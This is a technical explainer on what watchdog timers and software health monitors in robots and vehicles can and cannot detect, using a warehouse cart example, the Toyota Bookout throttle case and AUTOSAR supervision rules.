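# What watchdog timers can and cannot detect in autonomous systems

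## Running, on time and right

A watchdog timer is a countdown, in hardware or software, that resets or stops a machine unless the program it monitors restarts the countdown in time. Engineers call the restarting signal a kick. If the program crashes or gets stuck, the kicks stop, the countdown runs out, and the timer either reboots the computer or forces the machine into a safe state, which is one that its designers presume to be free of unreasonable risk (for instance, motors off and brakes on). The countdown typically lasts between ten milliseconds and a minute. Space probes carry watchdogs because nobody is there to press a reset button, and robots carry them because a person would press it too late.

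A robot or driverless car can do harm even when all its programs run on schedule, because its software has mapped the surroundings wrongly or chosen a bad manoeuvre. Whether a watchdog can help in that case depends on what it monitors.

### The loop and the monitors around it

For example, a driverless cart might travel down a warehouse corridor at 2 m/s. A laser scanner on its front measures the distance to nearby objects by timing how long pulses of light take to bounce back. The cart's software uses these distances to update its world model, which is its estimate of where the cart is, what surrounds it and how those things will move. The world model marks some of the surroundings as free space, meaning safe to move through. A planner then picks a speed and a path through the free space, and a motor controller turns both into wheel movement. A tenth of a second later, the cart has moved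 20 cm and the planner runs again with newer measurements.

Roboticists describe autonomous machines in general this way. The book *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) follows a cycle of perceiving, thinking and acting. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines its subject as artificial systems that perceive, model and act on the physical world through continuous feedback.

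The planner works from the world model, not the corridor itself, so if a wall is missing from the model, the planner will compute a path through it that is valid according to the model. Feedback corrects many smaller mismatches. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* lists sensor noise, outside disturbances, motor limits and inaccuracies in a robot's model of its own motion as problems every robot faces. If a wheel slips by two centimetres, the next scan shows the cart two centimetres off, and the planner steers back. Feedback can correct a mistake only if a later measurement reveals it, so it can't help when the scanner misses the same object in every scan.

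Engineers can attach monitors at several places in the loop. The simplest are timing monitors, which check only when, how often and in what order events occur. A plain watchdog timer is one. Another checks for a heartbeat, a message that a component sends at a regular interval to show that it is running. Task supervisors check whether a component meets its timing contract, which states the rate, deadline and order in which it must do its work. For example, a contract might require the planner to finish every 100 ms, and only after the scanner's data have arrived.

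Other monitors check a component's output. A plausibility test might check whether a measured distance has changed more than is physically possible since the previous scan. A checker is a separate component that tests another component's output against safety rules, such as requiring that the cart always be able to stop within the free space ahead. It can block or replace an output that breaks the rules.

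### Faults, errors and failures

"Fault", "error" and "failure" are near synonyms in everyday speech, but *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes them. A system's service is its behaviour as its user perceives it, where the user may be a person or the next component. Service is correct when it implements the system's function, which is what the system is intended to do. A failure is the event of delivered service departing from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the actual or judged cause of an error.

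On the cart, the chain might start with a loose screw in the scanner's mount, a fault that stays dormant until vibration tilts the scanner. The world model then shows the left wall half a metre from its true position, which is an error. The perception software fails when it passes that map to the planner, and for the planner that failure is an external fault. The planner may then steer the cart into the wall, but many errors never get that far. A fresh scan may overwrite the bad value before anything uses it, or the cart may have no reason to go near the left wall.

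Avižienis and colleagues deliberately measure failure against a system's intended function rather than its written specification. If the cart's specification reads "drive wherever the scanner reports no obstacle", the cart could follow it exactly and still hit something. In their terms, the crash would uncover a specification fault, and they add that people may recognise such a failure only afterwards, from its consequences. This is a problem for monitor designers because a monitor can check a component only against what somebody thought to write down.

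Practitioners do not all define "error" and "failure" the same way. CentOS's *Watchdogs*, a guide from a Linux project with an automotive branch, defines an error as an observable deviation from correct operation and a failure as the termination of the system's intended behaviour. By those definitions, a misplaced wall on a machine's map is not yet an error if nobody has noticed it. The 2004 taxonomy calls it a latent error, so that taxonomy is a better fit for machines that can use a wrong map for some time without any outward sign.

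The taxonomy also sorts failures by what is wrong with the output:

| Failure | What is wrong | Example from the cart's planner |
|---|---|---|
| Content failure | The information | It orders 2 m/s towards a wall, exactly on schedule |
| Timing failure | The moment of arrival, or the duration | It orders the right braking, 400 ms late |
| Halt | Both, because the output freezes or stops | It hangs, and no further order arrives |
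| Erratic failure | Both, while output continues | It sends meaningless orders at random moments |

Strictly, then, silence is a halt and not a timing failure. But when a deadline passes, a timing monitor cannot distinguish a component that is late from one that will never answer. A wider definition is therefore more practical for watchdogs. A timing failure is an output that comes too early, too late or never, and a content failure is an output that comes on time with the wrong value. Under these definitions, a frozen planner can cause either. If its orders stop, that is a timing failure. If another routine keeps re-sending its last order every 100 ms, the orders arrive on time but are out of date, which is a content failure.

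Avižienis and colleagues classify failures separately by whether they are detected. A failure is signalled if some mechanism catches the loss of correct service and raises a warning, and unsignalled otherwise. The detecting mechanism can itself fail, by raising a false alarm or by missing a real failure. If a watchdog stops the cart for no reason, the cart blocks the corridor. Engineers who then lengthen the countdown to avoid false alarms also lengthen the distance the cart travels after a real hang.

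### Two meanings of "liveness"

Engineers often say that a watchdog checks liveness, meaning that a component still responds. ROS 2, a widely used set of communication software for robots, spells it "liveliness" in its documentation. According to its *Quality of Service settings*, a program that publishes messages counts as alive for a fixed "lease duration" after it last published something or asserted that it was still there. When the lease runs out, the system raises an event and the developer decides how to handle it. In the automatic setting, a message from any publisher in a node, which is one program module in a robot, renews the lease for all of that node's publishers. A node can therefore stop publishing its obstacle map and still count as alive because it keeps publishing its battery level. A separate deadline setting on the map's channel would detect the missing maps.

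The same usage is common in data centres. Kubernetes, a system that runs and restarts programs across many servers, has a "liveness probe" for catching programs that are running but can make no progress. According to Kubernetes' *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes*, by default the probe runs every ten seconds, waits one second for a reply, and triggers a restart after three failures in a row. If the probe is a web request, only the reply's numeric status code counts, so a page of nonsense passes if its code means "OK". A simpler variant only tries to open a connection, and it passes even if the program closes the connection at once.

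Theoretical computer science has an older and quite different meaning. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) divided the claims that can be proved about a program into safety properties, which state that something will not happen (for example, that the program never stops with a wrong answer), and liveness properties, which state that something must happen (for example, that the program eventually stops).

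In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) describe safety as a "bad thing" never happening and liveness as a "good thing" eventually happening, and they formally define liveness. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property P as the set of runs that satisfy it.

- P is a safety property if every run that violates P has a finite beginning after which no continuation whatever could satisfy P. The bad thing happens at an identifiable point, and nothing later can undo it.
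- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has some continuation β such that the whole run αβ satisfies P. However long the good thing has failed to happen, it may still happen.

It follows that no finite observation can refute a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider make this point in a footnote, quoting Cicero's line "While there's life there's hope." If the claim is that the planner will eventually deliver a path, even a year without output does not disprove it.

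A watchdog cannot wait that long, so it cannot check liveness in this sense. It checks a claim with a time limit, such as "a kick arrives within 300 ms of the previous one", and the time limit makes the claim a safety property. Lamport's *Session 9 Liveness*, part of an online tutorial, uses the example of a program that finishes in less than a billion years. That is a safety property because the first billion years are enough to show whether it holds. Similarly, once the clock, counted as part of the state, shows 300 ms without a kick, the watchdog's rule is permanently broken. Because the watchdog decides at that point, it treats a planner that would have answered after 301 ms the same as one that would never have answered.

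Lamport also says that the exact moment of a timeout generally affects a program's performance, not its correctness. He has things like lost messages in mind. On a vehicle the timing matters much more, because the vehicle keeps moving until the timeout.

### Safety, and the surroundings

A safety property in Lamport's sense requires that some bad thing never happens, but the bad thing need not involve harm to anyone. "The cart never goes 300 ms without a kick" and "the cart never hits anything" are both safety properties. A cart that never leaves its charging station satisfies the second but is useless. Lamport notes similarly that if programs must not enter a critical section of code at the same time, they comply trivially when none of them ever enters it. Useful requirements therefore tend to combine a safety property with a liveness property, as in "the cart eventually reaches the loading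 bay, and hits nothing on the way". Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

By a safe robot, the public means one that is behaviourally safe, which means that its actions do not harm the people and things around it. The closest term in the 2004 taxonomy is "safety", defined as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. Behavioural safety depends on where the machine is. The order "straight ahead at 2 m/s" is harmless in an empty corridor and dangerous one metre from a closed door, even if it takes the same number of milliseconds to compute in both places. Judging the order requires information about the door, but the 300 ms rule covers only the timing of the kick.

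### The cart and the glass door

The cart brakes at 2 m/s², so from 2 m/s it needs one second and v²/2a = 4/4 = 1 m to stop. The planner runs every 100 ms and kicks the watchdog at the end of each run. The watchdog times out after 300 ms without a kick, which leaves room for two missed kicks, and then applies the brakes without going through the planner. Until then, the motor controller keeps following the last command it received.

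Suppose first that the planner hangs 4 m before the end of the corridor, just after a kick, which is the worst moment. The cart continues at full speed for 300 ms and covers 0.6 m, then brakes over another metre. It stops 1.3 s after the hang, with 2.4 m to spare. CentOS frames the same calculation as a comparison of two intervals, in which the time a system needs to detect and handle a fault must be shorter than the time the fault needs to produce a hazard. Without brakes the cart would have reached the end of the corridor in 2 s, so the watchdog stops it in time.

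Now suppose the planner does not hang, but the corridor ends in a closed glass door. The scanner's light passes through the glass and reflects off the shelves behind it, so the world model marks the doorway as free space. Every 100 ms the planner reads the world model, finds a clear path, commands 2 m/s straight ahead and kicks the watchdog. The cart needs at least 1 m to stop, so it must start braking at least half a second, or five planner runs, before it would hit the glass. Does any monitor on the cart raise an alarm before then, and if not, what would the cart's builders have to add?

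## How a hardware watchdog timer works

The cart's watchdog is a small circuit with an input for the kick and an output wired to the brakes. The faults it can detect depend on which kicks it accepts. A simple timer accepts any kick that arrives before the countdown ends. A windowed timer also rejects kicks that arrive too early, and a challenge-response timer accepts a kick only if it carries the right answer to a small calculation.

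### A countdown with its own clock

Inside a simple watchdog, a counter starts at a preset value and drops by one at each clock tick. The program kicks the watchdog by changing the voltage on a pin, which returns the counter to the preset value. If the counter reaches zero, the circuit switches its output, which resets the processor or, on the cart, applies the brakes.

A hardware watchdog timer catches a program that has stopped making progress. Analog Devices' *Improving Industrial Functional Safety Compliance with High Performance Supervisory Circuits* gives two examples, a program stuck in a loop and one that runs only five of the ten subroutines in its cycle. If a cart's program is meant to kick (reset) the timer after the tenth subroutine but hangs after the fifth, it never reaches the kick.

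A simple timer with a 300 ms timeout does not detect a cycle that takes 250 ms instead of 100 ms, because the kick still arrives in time. It also does not detect a cycle that finishes far too soon or runs its subroutines in the wrong order. The worst case is a runaway loop that contains the kick instruction, because it refills the counter thousands of times a second while the rest of the program does nothing.

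Many processors have a watchdog built into the same chip. This is cheap, but a single fault can then disable both the program and its monitor. If both run from one oscillator and it stops, the planner and the countdown freeze together, and nothing applies the brakes. If the oscillator slows to half speed, the planner runs every 200 ms and the countdown takes 600 ms. The kicks still arrive before the countdown ends, so the watchdog does not detect the slowdown, but the cart would now travel 1.2 m after a hang before the brakes came on.

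In Compliance Magazine's *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems* recommends a watchdog that is outside the processor chip and has its own clock and a reliable power supply. In some designs, each processor core has an internal watchdog that can restart that core alone, and an external watchdog with its own oscillator acts if the local restart fails.

### Rejecting early kicks

A windowed watchdog has a lower time limit as well as an upper one. On the cart, the window might open 60 ms after the previous kick and close at 300 ms. The runaway loop would then trigger an alarm almost immediately, because its second kick would arrive within microseconds of its first.

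An early kick can also reveal skipped work. Suppose the planner starts a run every 100 ms and normally needs 80 ms to finish, so it kicks at 80, 180 and 280 ms. In the run that starts at 300 ms, a fault makes the planner skip the path search, so it kicks at 305 ms. That is only 25 ms after the previous kick, which is too soon, so the watchdog raises an alarm.

But a watchdog that tolerates one bad kick will miss this fault. The planner keeps skipping the search but still starts on schedule, so its next kicks come at 405 and 505 ms, and the gaps return to the normal 100 ms. Such tolerance is a normal feature. In Compliance Magazine describes windowed timers that count errors, reset the processor only when the count reaches a limit, and let the program clear its errors by returning to correct timing. This prevents needless stops after a brief delay, but the timer misses some faults that disturb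 the timing only once.

A windowed watchdog doesn't check whether subroutines ran in the right order, so engineers add logical monitoring. In the version that Analog Devices describes, each routine writes a unique marker into a list, and the program kicks the watchdog at the end of the cycle only if every marker is correct. A skipped routine leaves a gap in the list, which prevents the kick. This method doesn't detect a routine that writes the right marker after computing the wrong result.

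### Asking for an answer

In all these designs, the kick is only a pulse, which a badly damaged processor might still produce. A challenge-response watchdog instead sends the processor a number, and the processor must calculate a second number from it and send that back within the time window.

Analog Devices explains how this works in one of its chips, the MAX42500. The chip holds an eight-bit number in a linear-feedback shift register, which is a row of bits that moves one place at each step and fills the empty place with a bit calculated from the others. The rule for the new bit is given by the polynomial x⁸ + x⁶ + x⁵ + x⁴ + 1. The processor has to do the following:

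1. Read the current number from the watchdog.
2. Look at bits 8, 6, 5 and 4, counting from the right. If an odd number of them are 1, the new bit is 1, and otherwise it is 0.
3. Shift all the bits one place to the left, dropping the leftmost.
4. Put the new bit in the empty place on the right and send the result back.

Starting from 10110010, four rounds go like this:

| Challenge | Bits 8, 6, 5, 4 | New bit | Correct response |
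|---|---|---|---|
| 10110010 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 01100101 |
| 01100101 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 11001011 |
| 11001011 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 10010110 |
| 10010110 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 00101100 |

Each correct response becomes the next challenge. With this polynomial, the sequence passes through all 255 non-zero values before it repeats. A processor that keeps sending the same byte therefore fails by the second round, and a random byte has only about a 1 in 256 chance of being correct.

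In Compliance Magazine describes two other versions of the challenge-response timer. One issues four challenges in a fixed order, and the other uses a single starting value to determine the next four responses. The magazine recommends challenge-response timers for systems with the highest safety requirements, on the grounds that they test whether the processor is running the right code in the right order.

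A correct answer shows that a piece of code ran only if the answer depends on that code. Engineers can make several routines each contribute part of the answer, so that it will be wrong if any of them doesn't run. If one short routine calculates the whole answer, a correct answer shows only that this routine ran and that the processor can still shift bits. In either case the question is only about a number in a register, so the cart's processor can answer correctly every time while the planner steers towards the glass door.

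### What diagnostic coverage measures

Safety standards rate these techniques by their diagnostic coverage, which is the share of a component's dangerous hardware failures that a check detects. If λ_DD is the rate of dangerous failures that the check detects and λ_DU the rate of those it misses, then

DC = λ_DD / (λ_DD + λ_DU).

IEC 61508, the general international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, sorts coverage into low (60 per cent), medium (90 per cent) and high (99 per cent). Table A.10 in its second part sets the maximum coverage allowed for each technique against failures in the program sequence. Analog Devices reproduces these maximums, and the last column below applies them to 1,000 dangerous failures of this kind.

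| Technique | Maximum coverage | Failures missed, at best |
|---|---|---|
| Watchdog with its own clock, no window | Low (60%) | 400 |
| Watchdog with its own clock and a window | Medium (90%) | 100 |
| Timing and logical monitoring combined | High (99%) | 10 |

ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, uses the same ratings. Microchip's *Safety Mechanisms Grouped by Technique References* lists them, along with a medium rating for logical monitoring that doesn't check timing.

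These figures are maximums, and a particular product may fall well short of them. Analog Devices notes that engineers can validate a claimed figure only through fault insertion testing, which means deliberately causing faults and counting how many the watchdog detects. The three rows for watchdogs don't include challenge-response timers. The company argues that these can detect more than combined monitoring because they test whether the processor can still calculate, but it gives no percentage.

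The 99 per cent figure covers only hardware failures that disturb the program sequence, such as a damaged circuit that makes the processor jump to the wrong instruction. It does not mean that the watchdog prevents 99 per cent of accidents. A watchdog also catches some software bugs. *In Compliance Magazine* mentions a task that waits forever for a signal and a faulty pointer that sends the program to an invalid place in memory. These do not count towards the percentage because they are design mistakes, not hardware failures. Hitting a glass door would not change the watchdog's diagnostic coverage either, however often it happened, because no hardware on the cart has failed.

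### Choosing the timeout

The timeout must be long enough for a properly working program to reset the timer before it expires, and short enough for the machine to reach a safe state before a fault causes harm.

The program's slowest normal cycle sets the lower bound on the timeout. Suppose the cart's planner usually takes 80 ms but needs 220 ms in a crowded loading bay. It kicks the timer at 80 ms, starts its next run at 100 ms, and finishes and kicks again at 320 ms, so the gap between kicks is 240 ms. A timeout of 200 ms would stop a healthy cart, while 300 ms leaves a margin of 60 ms.

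The fault-tolerant time interval, which is how long an unchecked fault takes to cause harm, sets the upper bound on the timeout. *In Compliance Magazine* lists both this interval and the longest uninterruptible task as starting points for the timeout, and suggests adding some margin. Adding margin makes sense for the task, but it has to be subtracted from the fault-tolerant interval.

For a cart moving at speed v with braking deceleration a, a hang just after a kick leads to a stopping distance of

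d = vT + v²/2a,

where T is the timeout. For the cart, this gives the familiar 0.6 m before the timeout and 1.0 m of braking, or 1.6 m in total. If the corridor ends 4 m ahead, the longest timeout that would still work is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 s, so 300 ms is comfortably short.

Obstacles can be much closer than 4 m, though, and this affects the planner as well as the watchdog. A working planner could wait until about 1 m before a wall to start braking. But if it commands full speed at that point, kicks the watchdog and then hangs, the cart will travel another 1.6 m. The planner should therefore never command full speed with less than 1.6 m of free space ahead, which is 0.6 m more than it needs when it is working.

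Every delay adds to this distance. If the watchdog waits 50 ms after the timeout before it acts, and the brakes take another 100 ms to engage, the cart needs 0.3 m more to stop. A watchdog that tolerates a few late kicks takes even longer to respond. Speed matters even more, since the distance before the timeout grows in proportion to speed and the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. At 4 m/s, the same cart would need 1.2 + 4.0 = 5.2 m.

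All this assumes that the kicks stop when the planner hangs. Whether they do depends on which piece of code sends them.

### A kick from the wrong place

Processors have timers that can interrupt whatever program is running. At each tick, the processor pauses its current task, runs a short interrupt routine and then returns to the task. The routine's regular timing makes it a convenient place to kick the watchdog, but the kicks would continue even if the task that matters had failed.

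This was one of the technical issues in Bookout v. Toyota, a lawsuit over a fatal 2007 crash of a 2005 Toyota Camry. The case went to trial in Oklahoma in October 2013. The Camry had an electronic throttle. Sensors measured the position of the accelerator pedal, a computer calculated how far to open the throttle, and a motor moved the throttle valve, which controls the engine's power by controlling how much air enters it. The plaintiffs argued that this system had caused the car to accelerate against the driver's will. Toyota blamed driver error.

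Two software experts testified for the plaintiffs. Michael Barr, an embedded software engineer, had spent about 18 months examining Toyota's source code with a team. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University had not seen the source code but had reviewed other evidence. According to Barr's trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the main processor ran 24 tasks that were all supposed to stay active. One of them, called Task X in the court documents, calculated the throttle angle from the pedal position and contained most of the software's failsafes.

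The operating system kept one bit in memory for each task and ran the task only while that bit was set. If a software bug or a radiation strike cleared the bit for Task X, Task X would never run again. But a separate motor control task would keep working and could hold the throttle at the last angle Task X had calculated.

In his slides, Barr faults Toyota for restarting the watchdog from a timer interrupt. In *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety*, Koopman (2014) gives the same account, citing the trial transcript. He adds that the watchdog could detect the death of only one task, which ran every millisecond, and that the software ignored the operating system's error codes for dead tasks.

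Barr's slides also list what happened when each of the 24 tasks was killed on its own, based on vehicle tests and code analysis. The watchdog reset the computer only when the 1 ms task died. For 15 tasks, nothing detected the death in at least one vehicle test. The other eight deaths, including Task X's, led to an engine stall or a cut in power through other mechanisms, in four cases only after the driver moved a pedal.

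NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) describes the watchdog differently. According to NASA, the software restarted it from the lowest-priority task, which runs only when no other task needs the processor. That would be a better place to restart it, because if another task took all the processor time, the lowest-priority task could not run and the watchdog would time out.

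The two accounts cannot both be right, but the criticism that the watchdog can miss dead tasks holds under either one. If Task X died, it would use no processor time, so the lowest-priority task would get more chances to run and would keep kicking the watchdog.

A watchdog that required each kick to arrive within a time window, or to include the right answer to a challenge, wouldn't have helped. Timer interrupts are very regular, so their kicks would fall inside any sensible window, and the interrupt routine could also calculate the answer.

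### The brake echo check

The Camry had a second processor that monitored the main one, partly through a "brake echo" check. The main processor sent its reading of the brake pedal's state to the monitor, which compared it with the actual state. If Task X was dead and the driver pressed or released the brake, the two would no longer match. According to David Cummings, an engineer who reviewed the trial materials, the monitor would then force the throttle to idle after about 200 ms and stall the engine about three seconds later (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2016).

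This check did more than a timing monitor because it compared two values, but it worked only when the state of the brake pedal changed. If the driver was already braking, even lightly, when Task X stopped running, the driver had to release the pedal completely, not just pump it, to trigger the check. Barr showed a test under these conditions in which the failsafes did nothing for more than 30 seconds. He also objected that the check needed the driver to act after the unintended acceleration had started. He proposed a simpler rule in which the monitor resets the main computer if the driver is braking and the throttle isn't closing.

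### What caused the crash

The watchdog testimony shows that the software could fail to detect a dead task, but it does not show that a task died in the Camry in Oklahoma, for which the evidence is much weaker.

NASA had already looked for an electronic cause at the request of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator. Its engineers examined more than 280,000 lines of code and tested six cars bought from owners who had reported unintended acceleration. They identified two hypothetical ways the electronics could open the throttle without leaving an error code: a specific pair of faults in the pedal sensors, and a software malfunction in the main processor that the monitor failed to detect. They found no path through the code that led to such a malfunction and no proof that the electronics had caused the reported incidents.

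NASA also warned that this absence of proof "does not vindicate the system", because no reasonable amount of testing could show that such complex software was free of errors. It still concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings drivers had reported. Ray LaHood, then the US transport secretary, went further and announced that there was no electronic cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas.

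The plaintiffs' experts had some information that NASA lacked. NASA believed that the 2005 Camry's main memory could detect and correct flipped bits, but Barr and Koopman both said it could not. After the verdict, Barr wrote that his team had found the specific defects that NASA could not, in a post included in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013). He was more cautious in his trial slides, where he said the death of Task X was more likely than not but conceded that he could not identify the specific defects with complete certainty, because restarting the car would have erased the evidence.

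The jury awarded $1.5 million each to the driver, Jean Bookout, and to the estate of the other victim. Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages. As of Koopman's 2014 account, the company still denied that its throttle control was flawed.

Cummings accepts that Toyota's software probably had bugs, as all complex software does, but he calls the theory that Task X's death caused the crash not credible. His argument in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine goes through each place where the driver's foot could have been when the task died:

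- On the accelerator. When she moved her foot to the brake, the brake echo check would have forced the throttle to idle within about 200 ms, and the brakes would have stopped the car.
- On the brake. She would have had to lift her foot off the accelerator first. Task X seems to have run every 8 ms, so it would have set the throttle to idle before her foot reached the brake. When the task then died, the throttle would have stayed at idle.
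- On neither pedal. The throttle would again have been at idle, unless the task died in the brief moment before it registered the released accelerator. In that case, pressing the brake would have triggered the check.

The second case is a serious problem for Barr's theory, which relies on a driver who pumped the brake without fully releasing it. This matters only if the throttle was open, and Cummings gives a good reason to think it would have been closed. Barr's answer, in his slides, is that a single memory corruption could both kill the task and open the throttle. He also testified that the brake echo check was not fully reliable. But according to Cummings, Barr gave no specific reason for this at trial, and the check worked in every test he discussed.

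Some physical evidence suggested that the throttle was open. Koopman mentions 150 feet of skid marks, and the plaintiffs argued that the car should have stopped in a shorter distance. But an open throttle would not show that a dead task had opened it. Neither side was disinterested, since Barr and Koopman testified for the plaintiffs and several carmakers have retained Cummings's company since his review. Task X's death could have caused the crash, but the published evidence does not demonstrate that it did.

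The design flaw matters whether or not it contributed to that crash, and the cart could easily have the same one. Suppose its builders move the kick from the end of the planner's run to a timer interrupt. If the planner then hangs 4 m before the end of the corridor, the interrupt keeps kicking the watchdog on time, the brakes never come on, and the cart hits the end of the corridor two seconds later. Koopman's rule that the death of any single task must stop the kick would prevent this. To follow it, the program has to check that each of its tasks is still running before it restarts the countdown.

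## Supervising tasks and messages

To follow Koopman's rule, the cart needs a program that monitors all the others and kicks the hardware watchdog only while they are all running properly. AUTOSAR, an association of carmakers and suppliers that writes common standards for vehicle software, has specified such a program in detail. AUTOSAR calls it Watchdog Manager on small controllers and Platform Health Management on larger computers. *Specification of Platform Health Management* (2025) contains AUTOSAR's current rules for the larger computers, and the next release is due to be presented on 3 December 2026, according to AUTOSAR's *Release Event R26-11*.

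### Counting, timing and ordering checkpoints

The supervision relies on checkpoints, which are places in a program where developers have inserted an instruction to report that the program has got that far. Each report identifies the checkpoint but contains no information about the data the program is working on. AUTOSAR's *Requirements on Health Monitoring* (2019) describes these reports as the only way an application can report its progress.

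The cart's planner could have three checkpoints: "read" when it takes the newest laser scan, "plan" when it searches for a path, and "publish" when it sends the path to the motor controller. Alive supervision counts checkpoints, deadline supervision measures the time between two of them, and logical supervision checks their order.

For alive supervision, the cart's builders might expect ten "publish" checkpoints a second, with a tolerance of one either way. The supervisor then works like this:

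1. At the start of each one-second reference cycle, it sets an alive counter to zero.
2. Each time the planner reaches "publish", it adds one to the counter.
3. At the end of the second, it checks that the counter c satisfies 9 ≤ c ≤ 11. If not, the cycle has failed.
4. It compares its count of failed cycles with a second tolerance, which the builders also choose. A count of zero gives the status OK. A count above zero but within the tolerance gives FAILED, from which the planner can still recover. A higher count gives EXPIRED, and the supervision stops.

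Eclipse S-CORE's *Health Monitor*, which documents a similar monitor from an open-source vehicle software project, gives the rule for alive counts as "not too many, not too few". The upper limit catches a runaway loop. But a count over a whole second gives little information about spacing. Ten checkpoints in the first 200 ms and none in the next 800 ms would pass, and the cart travels 1.6 m in that gap.

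Counting also detects hangs slowly. If a normal run takes 60 ms, the planner publishes at 60 ms and every 100 ms after that. If it hangs just after the ninth "publish", at 860 ms, the first second still passes the check with a count of nine. The next second ends with a count of zero, 1.14 s after the hang, when the cart has gone 2.28 m. The cart needs another metre to brake, so it stops 0.72 m short of a wall that was 4 m away at the time of the hang. If the builders tolerate one failed cycle, the alarm comes a second later, after the cart has hit the wall.

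Deadline supervision reacts faster to a hang in the middle of a run. On the cart it requires

20 ms ≤ t(publish) − t(read) ≤ 80 ms.

If the planner hangs during the path search, the alarm comes 80 ms after "read", by which time the cart has moved 16 cm. The lower limit catches a planner that finishes too early. AUTOSAR requires all times to come from the reporting process so that delays in reporting don't distort the result.

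The rule has to cover a "publish" that never arrives, because a comparison that runs only on arrival would never run for a hung planner. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Watchdog Manager* (2020) lists timeout detection for deadlines as an addition of November 2019, nine years after deadline supervision itself. Even with a timeout, the rule misses a planner that hangs after one "publish" and before the next "read", because no measurement is in progress then. Only the alive counter detects that hang.

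A fixed limit also causes trouble when the workload varies. The 220 ms run in the crowded loading bay would exceed the 80 ms limit. AUTOSAR lets developers set different limits for different operating modes, but a process keeps the limits it started with until it exits. The cart would have to restart its planner at the entrance to the loading bay to get a longer limit.

Logical supervision compares the sequence of checkpoints with a graph that developers define in advance. The cart's graph allows only one route, from "read" to "plan" to "publish" and back to "read". A planner that goes straight from "read" to "publish" violates that order immediately.

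Most real programs branch, however. At a branch, AUTOSAR requires the program to enter exactly one of the alternatives, and the choice depends on conditions at run time. If the cart's planner had one branch for "clear, keep going" and another for "blocked, brake", logical supervision would accept either branch when the cart was in front of the glass door.

Deadline and logical supervision have no FAILED status, so a single violation leads to EXPIRED. Each rule catches faults that the others miss:

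| Fault in the planner | Alive (9 to 11 a second) | Deadline (20 to 80 ms) | Logical (read, plan, publish) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangs during the path search | Detects | Detects | Misses |
| Hangs between two runs | Detects | Misses | Misses |
| Starts a run every 200 ms, not every 100 ms | Detects | Misses | Misses |
| Takes 95 ms per run | Misses | Detects | Misses |
| Skips the path search but still takes 30 ms | Misses | Misses | Detects |

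### When the hardware watchdog gets its kick

Each of these supervisions has its own status. AUTOSAR sets the global status for a group of related processes to the worst of their individual statuses. If the planner's alive and logical supervisions are OK but its deadline supervision is EXPIRED, the global status is EXPIRED.

That alone does not stop the kicks. Platform Health Management first notifies State Management, the module that decides which programs should be running. On the cart, State Management might shut down the planner and start a simple braking program. A watchdog reset would interrupt every function on the computer, so AUTOSAR treats it as a last resort. Platform Health Management stops its regular signal to the watchdog's driver, and orders a reset, if:

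- State Management does not acknowledge the notification within a preset time, or is not accepting notifications at all;
- State Management replies that it cannot handle the failure;
- the failure is in State Management itself, or in Execution Management, the module that starts and stops processes.

In the last case, developers can delay the reset to save data such as the cause of the error. Otherwise, the kicks continue even if an ordinary program has failed.

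The hardware watchdog also covers Platform Health Management. If that program crashes, it stops signaling the driver and the machine resets. In Eclipse S-CORE, a separate launch manager checks the health monitor, but only through alive supervision. A health monitor that compared every checkpoint with the wrong limits could therefore pass if it ran on schedule.

This arrangement would have detected the death of a task like Task X in the Camry, provided the task had its own checkpoint, because its alive counter would have stayed at zero. But when a whole process terminates, even through an illegal memory access, AUTOSAR has Platform Health Management stop the supervisions and set their results to "correct", so Execution Management has to raise the alarm. The exception is a process that has alive supervision and is allowed to end by itself. Platform Health Management reports a failure if such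 a process ends without being ordered to stop and without first reporting a special "terminating" checkpoint.

Developers can also switch supervision off while a program runs, for instance when the computer enters sleep mode. AUTOSAR warns that they must account for this in the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe, because nothing monitors the program in the meantime. AUTOSAR also lists a known limitation in which the global status may not change again when several failures follow one another, so State Management may receive no notice of the later ones.

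### A planner that ignores its input

A stub is a placeholder that stands in for a program and returns a fixed answer. Imagine that a developer replaces the cart's planner with a stub that goes through this routine every 100 ms:

- At 0 ms, it takes the newest scan, reports "read" and discards the scan.
- At 30 ms, it reports "plan", although it has no path search to run.
- At 60 ms, it reports "publish" and sends the message "straight ahead, clear".

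The alive counter reaches ten every second. The time from "read" to "publish" is 60 ms, well inside the limits, and the checkpoints come in the right order. All three supervisions are OK, so the global status is OK and the watchdog keeps getting kicked. The cart would still drive into the glass door, and also into a brick wall that the real planner would have avoided.

Without the pauses, the stub would finish in well under a millisecond and break the 20 ms lower limit. That limit can therefore catch a planner that gives up at once and returns a default answer. But it checks only elapsed time, so a stub with the pauses would still pass. Additional checkpoints inside the search would not help much, because the stub could report those too.

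This could happen by accident, because developers use stubs to test the rest of a system before one part is ready, and a stub could be left in a release. A real planner can behave in much the same way if it hits an internal error after 50 ms, catches it, and sends a default path so that the motor controller always has one to follow.

### Software that reports on its own health

For some years, AUTOSAR specified supervision of values as well as timing. Under its 2019 requirements, programs could report their condition through "health channels", and the supervisor compared the reports with preset limits. The channels were intended to detect problems such as high temperature, a heavily loaded data bus and low memory. They could also carry the supply voltage, the result of a memory test, or a status that an application gave itself.

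Some of these reports depend on the suspect program much more than others. The planner has no influence over a thermometer on the circuit board, so a temperature report is fairly independent evidence. A status that the planner works out itself is only as reliable as the planner. For example, it might report the share of laser pulses that returned a usable distance, which would be close to 100 per cent in front of the glass door because the shelves behind the glass reflect the light. The stub could simply send "healthy" every 100 ms.

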